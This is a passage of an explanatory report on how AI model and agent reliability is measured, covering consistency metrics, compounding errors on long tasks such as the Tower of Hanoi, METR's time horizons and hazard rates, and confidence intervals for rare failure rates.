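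Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Faisal breaks this down, with 31% of the errors involving positions, directions or paths in an image and 23% involving miscounted objects. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often models fail on image questions. If image questions made up 73% of the exam, for example, models would be no worse at them than at the others.

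The remaining 27% include failures at tasks that need no image, such as manipulating symbols according to a rule. The largest text category that Kelly and colleagues describe has 13 families and tests whether a model can obey a strict instruction that goes against its usual way of answering. A failure there may be another case of a familiar pattern overriding a detail of the question. The exam provides much less evidence about other kinds of reasoning. It has three families on arithmetic, two on cause and effect, and none on analogies, so a model could be poor at causal reasoning and lose very little of its score.

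Some image questions also require more than sight. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. A model might mistake yellow for green, a perception error, or pick the second letter, a counting error. A researcher could separate these by replacing the picture with a written list of the letters and their colours. If the model then answered correctly every time, the problem would lie in reading the image. If it still made mistakes, better vision alone would not fix them.

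Developers often let users choose how long a model's chain of thought should be, but Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved visual perception far less than text and symbolic tasks. A plausible explanation is that a model can check a sum by working it out again, but thinking longer about a picture still relies on its first interpretation of the picture. If that interpretation left out the steam above a mug, the model may only repeat the mistake more confidently after thinking longer.

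A model with tools might do better, because it could use code to crop the image, enlarge each mug and look again. The exam did not allow this, so its results cover only single responses. A forecaster interested in complete products would need to repeat the test with the product's own harness.

Kelly and colleagues argue that these failures are a by-product of how the field evaluates models. Most benchmarks reward correct answers to hard questions, so developers have little reason to remove rare errors on easy ones. This is plausible, but measuring the errors does not show their cause, which could instead be limits in how models process images. Their argument would be much stronger if developers started training for family pass^4 and the visual errors quickly disappeared.

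### Consistency in longer tasks

Humanity's First Exam tests one answer at a time. An AI agent, which uses tools to complete a task over many steps, can be inconsistent in more ways. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to see whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate.

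The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 tasks they took from GAIA involve browsing the web, handling files and combining several pieces of information. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and makes changes such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

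Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of the instructions, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data it received. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. From these tests they calculated twelve metrics in four groups, and combined some of them into an overall reliability score:

| Group | Metric | Weight in the overall score |
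|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run | 1/9 |
| | Same mix of actions | 1/18 |
| | Same order of actions | 1/18 |
| | Similar use of time, money and other resources | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 1/9 |
| | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 1/9 |
| | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 1/9 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1/3 |
| | Calibration | 0 |
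| | Discrimination | 0 |
| Safety | How often the agent obeys the rules | 0 |
| | How little harm its violations do | 0 |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score reflects both, so it represents the whole group. It is calculated here as one minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

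They found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, despite large gains in accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, and most models handled broken tools well. But they often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another, and some remained sensitive to rewording. They tended to take similar actions on each run but in a different order. On GAIA, newer models were no better at telling their successes from their failures.

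Rabanser and colleagues conclude that greater capability may not be enough to make agents dependable, and that developers may have to work on reliability directly. How well the evidence supports this depends partly on which behavior earns a high score.

### When failing every time counts as consistent

The measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is a rescaled version of the chance that two runs agree. Two runs of a task both succeed with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)², and doubling the sum and subtracting one gives (2p − 1)². The score is 1 for a task that the agent always solves, 0 for one that it solves half the time, and 1 again for one that it never solves.

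An agent can therefore improve at a task and lose points for it. Imagine two agents on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Both always solve the first 50. The older agent never solves the others, while the newer one solves each of them 80% of the time:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| pass^5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The newer agent is at least as good on every task and more likely to succeed five times in a row, but its consistency score is much lower. This could explain part of the reported lag, since models usually solve hard tasks only some of the time at first.

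Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggested that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. But smaller models may also score well on consistency because they fail the hard tasks every time. Comparing pass^5 on the same tasks would help to decide between these explanations.

Measuring consistency in this way is useful because a company can plan around an agent that always fails at refunds but handles everything else, and a score that merely repeated accuracy would not reveal this. Rabanser and colleagues state that a less capable system can be reliable within its limits. However, readers go wrong when they interpret a flat consistency score as a lack of progress.

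With only five runs per task, luck can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The researchers set temperature to zero for older models but used the providers' default settings for reasoning models, which do not allow a temperature of zero. If those defaults added randomness, newer models faced a harder test of consistency. The researchers still found reasoning models generally more reliable than the others.

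The metric for reworded instructions has a different weakness. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and rewording makes it fail 20 of those but solve 20 others. The agent would get a perfect score, even though the wording changed the result for 40 tasks. Grouping each task with its variants, as in Humanity's First Exam, would reveal these changes.

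### Equal weights

The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. Because these groups contain different numbers of metrics, an agent's ability to state its confidence accurately counts three times as much as whether it gets the same outcome on each run. Variation in cost and running time counts as much as variation in the outcome, though a company that uses an agent to issue refunds would probably care much more about the outcome.

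The weights also allow a nearly useless agent to get a perfect score. Suppose an agent solves one task in 100 and fails the other 99, always in the same way and at the same cost. It is completely confident about the task it solves and expects to fail the others. If broken tools and rewording don't change its results, it scores 1 for consistency, robustness and predictability, and therefore 1 overall, despite an accuracy of 1%.

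Rabanser and colleagues call their choice of metrics and weights subjective and recommend looking at the individual metrics that matter for a particular use. Their more specific findings are also better supported than the overall trend. The gap between pass@k and pass^k shows directly that agents fail tasks they can solve, and the finding that discrimination did not improve on GAIA does not depend on how the study defines consistency. But the study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so it cannot show that reliability has stalled in general.

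On Humanity's First Exam, the stronger models were far more reliable than the weakest, with family pass^4 rising from 18.6% to 92.4%. Part of the contrast comes from the measure, because an agent gets no credit under pass^k for failing every time. The tasks matter too, because once a model solves most questions more than half the time, further gains in accuracy also make its outcomes more consistent. A forecaster who wants to know when an agent can work unsupervised should therefore track pass^k alongside accuracy on a fixed set of tasks, and check whether the remaining failures fall on the same tasks from one model to the next.

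## How errors add up over long tasks

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to make one. The simplest model divides a task into n steps, gives each step the same probability e of going wrong, and assumes that a single error ruins the task. The agent succeeds only if every step goes right:

success = (1 − e)^n

The agent's chance of having made no errors falls to 50% after n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) steps, where e is the error rate per step. If errors are rare, n is close to 0.69 / e. This works out to 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%.

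The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient example because its length is easy to control. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length and squares the chance of success:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
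|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

A model with 99% accuracy per move would usually solve the puzzle with five disks and almost never with nine, even though its accuracy per move is the same for both. A sharp drop in success as disks are added is therefore weak evidence that the larger puzzle requires an ability the model lacks.

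*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises an optimistic implication of the same formula. To have even odds of completing a task, a model needs 50% accuracy per step if the task has one step, 71% if it has two, 84% for four, 92% for eight and about 96% for 16. Going from one step to two requires a gain of 21 percentage points, but going from eight to 16 requires only about four. Accuracy on a single-step benchmark could therefore improve more and more slowly while the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling.

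### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors on different steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs an error. Real agents can violate all three assumptions. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

An agent's ability to recover from errors makes the biggest difference. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, so the agent's chance of having avoided such damage falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69. A coding agent that runs its tests after each change can recover like this, while a model that has to print a list of moves in one go has fewer chances to.

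The formula also fails when errors cluster. If all of an agent's errors fall in a tenth of its tasks, it completes the other nine tenths, however long they are. But if one error makes the next more likely and the agent has to repair its errors, repairs become harder as errors accumulate.

The number of steps also depends on how the agent does the task. A model can list all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi or write a few lines of code that print them. The best-known dispute about long tasks centred on this difference.

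### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study by some of the GSM-Symbolic researchers, tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

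The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same systems: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. The models could not use tools. A simulator replayed each list of moves to check that every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right state, so a single wrong move made the answer a failure.

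On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly started to write less, although most were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a basic limit on how such models use extra computation. They also found that putting a solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped, even though the model then only had to carry it out.

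On the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. If half of all attempts contained a mistake by move 50, a constant error rate would be about 1.4% per move, and compounding would leave the model with about a 3% chance of completing all 255 moves. This agrees with the observed collapse. But the same error rate would give only 65% success on the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every time. Its error rate per move therefore seems to have been higher on the larger puzzle, whereas the simple formula is based on a constant rate.

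The differences between puzzles are even harder to explain with a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and typically went wrong by move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. Whatever the reason, forecasters cannot use the error rate on one kind of step to predict success on another.

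### The objections and the revised study

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the study in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that Lawsen says the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. Most damagingly, it pointed out that the Apple researchers had included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and had counted every failure to solve them against the models.

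Another objection was that models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, far below this limit, and suggests that they misjudged how much space they had.

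Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The programs show that the models knew the method, which is in many programming textbooks, but are only weak evidence of whether the models could use it to work through all 32,767 moves themselves.

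In their November 2025 revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main result still held, because the Tower of Hanoi collapse began at seven or eight disks and the River Crossing collapse at three pairs. They also pointed out that the first mistakes came long before the end of the answer. This is a good reply to the objection about length, since an illegal move at move 40 is an error, not a decision to stop. It does not explain why the chains of thought got shorter, and Lawsen's suggestion remains a plausible explanation for that.

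Two additions to the revised study are less convincing. In one, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, found that it still collapsed, and concluded that random sampling was not the main cause. But errors can compound without random sampling. A model that always picks its most probable move will still go wrong wherever that move is illegal, and a longer puzzle contains more such places. R1 did slightly better with sampling, solving 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, compared with none at temperature zero.

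They also supplied an algorithm for Checker Jumping to show that models' failure to benefit from instructions was not specific to the Tower of Hanoi. This algorithm searches by trial and error, backing up whenever it reaches a dead end. Carrying it out by hand can take many more steps than the solution contains, so it is a poor test of whether a model can follow a short list of instructions.

The corrected study still supports the conclusion that models from around the start of 2025 made errors when they wrote out long solutions, even when they probably knew the method. It does not show that later models fail at the same problem sizes, or that the limit applies to agents with tools, which can run a program instead of listing the moves.

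### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires what they call execution, but not planning, because the instructions specify exactly what to do. They gave a model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

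The first tests used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and their count measures a model's size. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

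Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers checked each addition separately, so a model that correctly added 12 to a wrong total got credit for that turn. An earlier mistake therefore could not lower later scores just by making the running total wrong.

The decline could have come from the growing amount of text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. The smaller models got worse even when the history had no errors, which shows that length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors. They call this further decline self-conditioning, meaning that a model is more likely to make new mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

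Increasing model size solved only part of the problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse when it contained errors. The Qwen3 reasoning models did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their chains of thought did not refer back to earlier answers, perhaps because the software had removed the reasoning behind those answers from the history. Training that rewards correct results rather than likely text may also have helped.

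This experiment tests the independence assumption directly, because the researchers controlled the errors and kept the task the same. In models that answer without reasoning, one error raised the chance of another, so assuming a constant error rate would overestimate how well these models do on long tasks. The researchers did not find this effect in the reasoning models they tested.

A second experiment gave models many words at once and measured the largest number they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, none of the large models could manage more than six. The last column below converts the results for reasoning models into the constant error rate that would produce them, using e = 1 − 0.8^(1/n):

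| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

These models date from 2025, and the implied rates apply only to adding small numbers. Some of the difference between models may reflect better methods rather than fewer slips, since a model can split a long sum into parts and check each one. The table does show that small differences in accuracy can greatly change how many steps a model can handle. All four models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps and be hard to tell apart, yet GPT-5 could handle about 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

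Sinha and colleagues argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues count executing an algorithm faithfully as part of reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. The practical difference matters more to a forecaster, because more reliable steps, better checking or a tool that does the arithmetic can fix execution errors but would not help a model that cannot find a method.

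### METR's time horizon

Most real work does not divide into identical steps that a researcher can count. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length, measured this way, of the tasks it completes with 50% probability. METR does not include the time the AI itself takes in this calculation.

The measurement uses a set of software tasks, currently 228. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times them. Software engineers try each task, usually about four times in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and a program scores the results.

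METR fits a curve to these results for each system:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success on tasks that take a person t minutes, a reflects the system's ability, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p = 0.5, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = a / b. The 80% horizon is the t at which p = 0.8.

How long a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems in general and compared this with the time it takes people. Difficulty rose with length overall but hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A task that takes a person ten times as long may not give an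 AI ten times as many chances to fail.

### A constant hazard rate

The formula for equal steps has a counterpart for tasks measured in minutes. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, success declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

success = 2^(−t / T)

where T is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

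Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It also predicts the horizon at other success rates. Setting success to 0.8 gives t = T × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322T, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be 1/69 of the 50% horizon, for the same reason that 99% accuracy per step leads to even odds of success after 69 steps.

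The measured 80% horizons were shorter than predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR estimated its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. Ord considered this difference within the margin of error for one model. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the time horizon at METR in 2025, found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, rather than the predicted three.

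People's results also departed from the constant-hazard curve. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would reduce this to about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected any mistakes.

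### Ord's revision

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out:

success = exp(−(t / s)^κ)

The number s sets the time scale, and κ (kappa) determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, rises if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. Estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model, with most around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The improvement in AI models had come mainly from a lower hazard at every point in the task, while κ had changed little.

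A declining hazard means that more failures happen early. For the same 50% horizon, the agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant hazard predicts. The two curves compare as follows for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| | Constant hazard | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
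| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |

Estimates of the time horizon at 99% reliability are extremely sensitive to the choice of curve. METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizons were 20 times longer. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires such reliability.

The curves do not establish that an agent becomes safer once it has got through the start of a task, although a declining hazard suggests this. If it were true, a supervisor could check the early work closely and the rest less closely.

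### Why one curve is not enough

A declining curve can arise even if no task has a declining hazard. Imagine an agent facing two kinds of task that look alike and take people equally long. On easy tasks its half-life is ten hours, and on hard ones it is 20 minutes. The hazard is constant in both cases, and half the tasks of every length are hard:

| Length of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
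|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 40 minutes | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| 60 minutes | 93% | 13% | 53% |
| 80 minutes | 91% | 6% | 49% |

In the last column, success falls by 26% over the first 20 minutes, 18% over the next 20, 12% over the next and 8% over the last. The decline slows because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. It doesn't show that the agent becomes safer as it works. If the agent gets through the first 20 minutes of a hard task, it is just as likely to fail in the next 20.

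Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that if a system's results follow METR's curve and its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. The ratios that Kwa and colleagues found are in this range. The same holds for a Weibull curve, where a fitted κ of 0.6 rules out only hazards that fall faster within each task than a κ of 0.6 implies. Collecting more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not remove the ambiguity.

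### What repeated runs add

If some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length, its runs of the same task will tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian report that in 83% of cases in METR's data, an AI system succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run. If human time determined the probability of success and the runs were independent, they would expect about 60%. Most of that 60% must come from tasks far shorter or longer than a system's horizon, because six independent runs with a 50% chance of success would all have the same result only 3% of the time. The gap between 83% and 60% means that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, or that something else makes runs of the same task alike.

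Zhao uses this agreement to investigate the hazard by comparing pass^2, the probability that two runs both succeed, with the ordinary success curve. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long, so pass^2 on 40-minute tasks should equal the success rate on 80-minute tasks.

This holds for the imaginary agent. Two runs on the same 40-minute task both succeed 91.2% of the time if the task is easy and 6.3% if it is hard. The average is 49%, which matches the table's figure for single runs on 80-minute tasks. The comparison correctly indicates a constant hazard, even though the overall curve seemed to show a declining one.

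If the hazard rises during a task, extra minutes at the end are more dangerous than a fresh start, so a task less than twice as long is already as risky as two runs. If the hazard falls, the equivalent task is more than twice as long. To see this in the mathematics, let z be the difficulty of a task and let w play the part of κ within it. The probability that one run succeeds is p = exp(−z·t^w). For two runs it is

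p² = exp(−2z·t^w) = exp(−z·(2^(1/w)·t)^w)

which is the probability that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/w) times as long. The difficulty z stays the same throughout, so the result holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length.

Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data. The table shows the results for the five most capable models in the older release, converted from Zhao's estimates of 1/w. A length ratio of 2 would mean a constant hazard:

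| Model | Length ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 |

All the intervals are below 2, which suggests a rising hazard, the opposite of what Ord inferred. These estimates exclude pairs of runs that started together, because a shared problem, such as a server fault, might end both runs and make the hazard seem to rise. Zhao's main analyses found no model in either release whose interval was entirely above 2, so they provide no evidence of a declining hazard.

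The newer release supports a rising hazard less clearly. Only five of its ten most capable models had enough runs at different times, and three of those had intervals entirely below 2. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten models had an interval entirely below 2. The result depends on where the human times come from, and Zhao could not identify why.

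### How far to trust Zhao's result

Zhao's argument that one curve cannot reveal the hazard follows from established results in survival analysis, and anyone can check an example like the one above. The paper's claim that hazards rise is weaker because it depends on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm.

Comparing the two curves assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with length. If long tasks varied more in difficulty than short ones, for example, the comparison could mislead. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows the spread of difficulty to change with length, while Zhao's does not. The comparison also assumes that runs are independent once the difficulty of the task is fixed, and separating them in time removes only some of the ways they could be related. Finally, METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not depend on the results in a way that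 distorts the comparison.

Calling the result a rising hazard also assumes that an hour-long task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, but METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, success will fall faster than a constant hazard predicts, even though the risk does not rise during any task. Shojaee and colleagues' results suggest this can happen, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first Tower of Hanoi mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

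Sinha and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because it follows the same task from turn to turn. Error rates rose in models without a chain of thought. However, the models in Zhao's table are reasoning models, and earlier mistakes did not affect the reasoning models whose histories Sinha and colleagues altered. Someone could settle the question by stopping long tasks at several points, scoring the work so far and repeating each task many times.

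Zhao's paper is also a recent single-author preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, code and writing. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results, and has published the code. Independent researchers should repeat the analysis before forecasters rely on it, particularly because the paper gives many intervals without correcting for the chance that some will look significant by luck.

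The agreement between runs is useful even if we don't know whether the hazard rises or falls. By definition, GPT-5 succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks whose length equals its 50% horizon. Zhao's estimates for the older data imply that after one success at such a task, it has nearly a 90% chance of succeeding at that task again. A company that wants to automate a recurring two-hour job can therefore learn much more from a few runs of that job than from the model's time horizon.

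## Estimating a failure rate from a limited number of trials

A few runs can show whether an agent usually succeeds at a job, but they cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. If a model fails in y of n independent trials, the natural estimate of its failure rate is p = y / n. Repeating the whole test many times would give estimates scattered around the true rate, with a standard deviation, or standard error, of about

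standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

When n is large, these estimates follow a normal curve, so the range p ± 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% confidence interval, contains the true rate in about 95% of tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urges developers to publish standard errors and the number of questions alongside every benchmark score. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. We need some such assumption to infer anything from a score about questions that weren't on the test.

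### Where the normal approximation fails

Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 matches one miss in 41 problems, a failure rate of 2.4%. The formula gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points and an interval from −2.3% to 7.2%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. If Astra had solved all 41, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, even though 41 successes don't prove that Astra never fails.

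Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test results with known true accuracies to measure how often such intervals miss the truth. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal curve.) With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. That figure is an average over true accuracies from 0% to 100%, and the intervals do much worse near the ends. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of answering all 100 questions correctly. The interval for its failure rate is then 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

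Three other methods give sensible results for 41 problems:

| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −2.3% to 7.2% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.6% | 0.4% to 12.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 8.6% | 0.1% to 12.9% |
| Bayesian | 0.1% to 8.4% | 0.6% to 12.6% |

The Wilson interval contains every possible true failure rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate instead of the observed one. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and tends to be wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the probability distribution obtained by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then updating on the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

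The normal approximation can work on benchmarks with thousands of questions, but for a failure rate, the number of failures matters more than the number of questions. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 questions has a 61% chance of a perfect score on a 5,000-question benchmark. The normal interval would then have zero width, which makes it as useless as it was for 41 problems.

### The rule of three

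A perfect score still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and bounding it at one in 100,000 takes 300,000. The bound is slightly lower than the upper limits in the table because it allows for error in one direction only. It is also not an estimate, since a model with 300 clean trials may fail once in 200 tasks or once in a million.

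One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, and two raise it to about 6.3 / n. A company that wants to bound the failure rate at 1% therefore needs about 470 trials if it expects one failure and 630 if it expects two. It should choose the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound too low.

The rule also requires independent trials under the conditions in which people will use the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. That evidence may no longer be valid after a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool. They also warn against inferring failure rates from incident reports, which rarely record how many tasks the system attempted.

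### Clustering and the effective sample size

On Humanity's First Exam, each model answered four prompts from each of 136 families six times each, for 3,264 answers in total. Answers within a family are correlated, as are answers to variants of one GSM-Symbolic template, so they should not be counted as 3,264 independent pieces of evidence.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish. If every family has m answers and any two answers in a family have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by the factor

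design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. With m = 24 and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.6 = 14.8, so 3,264 answers carry the information of about 220. Other correlations give:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size |
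|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,264 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 989 |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 413 |
| 0.6 | 14.8 | 221 |
| 1 | 24 | 136 |

Astra got 2.2% of single answers wrong. Treating all 3,264 answers as independent gives a Wilson interval of 1.8% to 2.8%. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the effective sample size to 220 and widens the interval to 0.9% to 5.1%. Astra's true correlation may be lower. In the simple model that roughly reproduced its scores, all its errors fell in ten families that it got wrong 29% of the time. If that were so, the correlation would be 0.27 and the effective sample size about 450.

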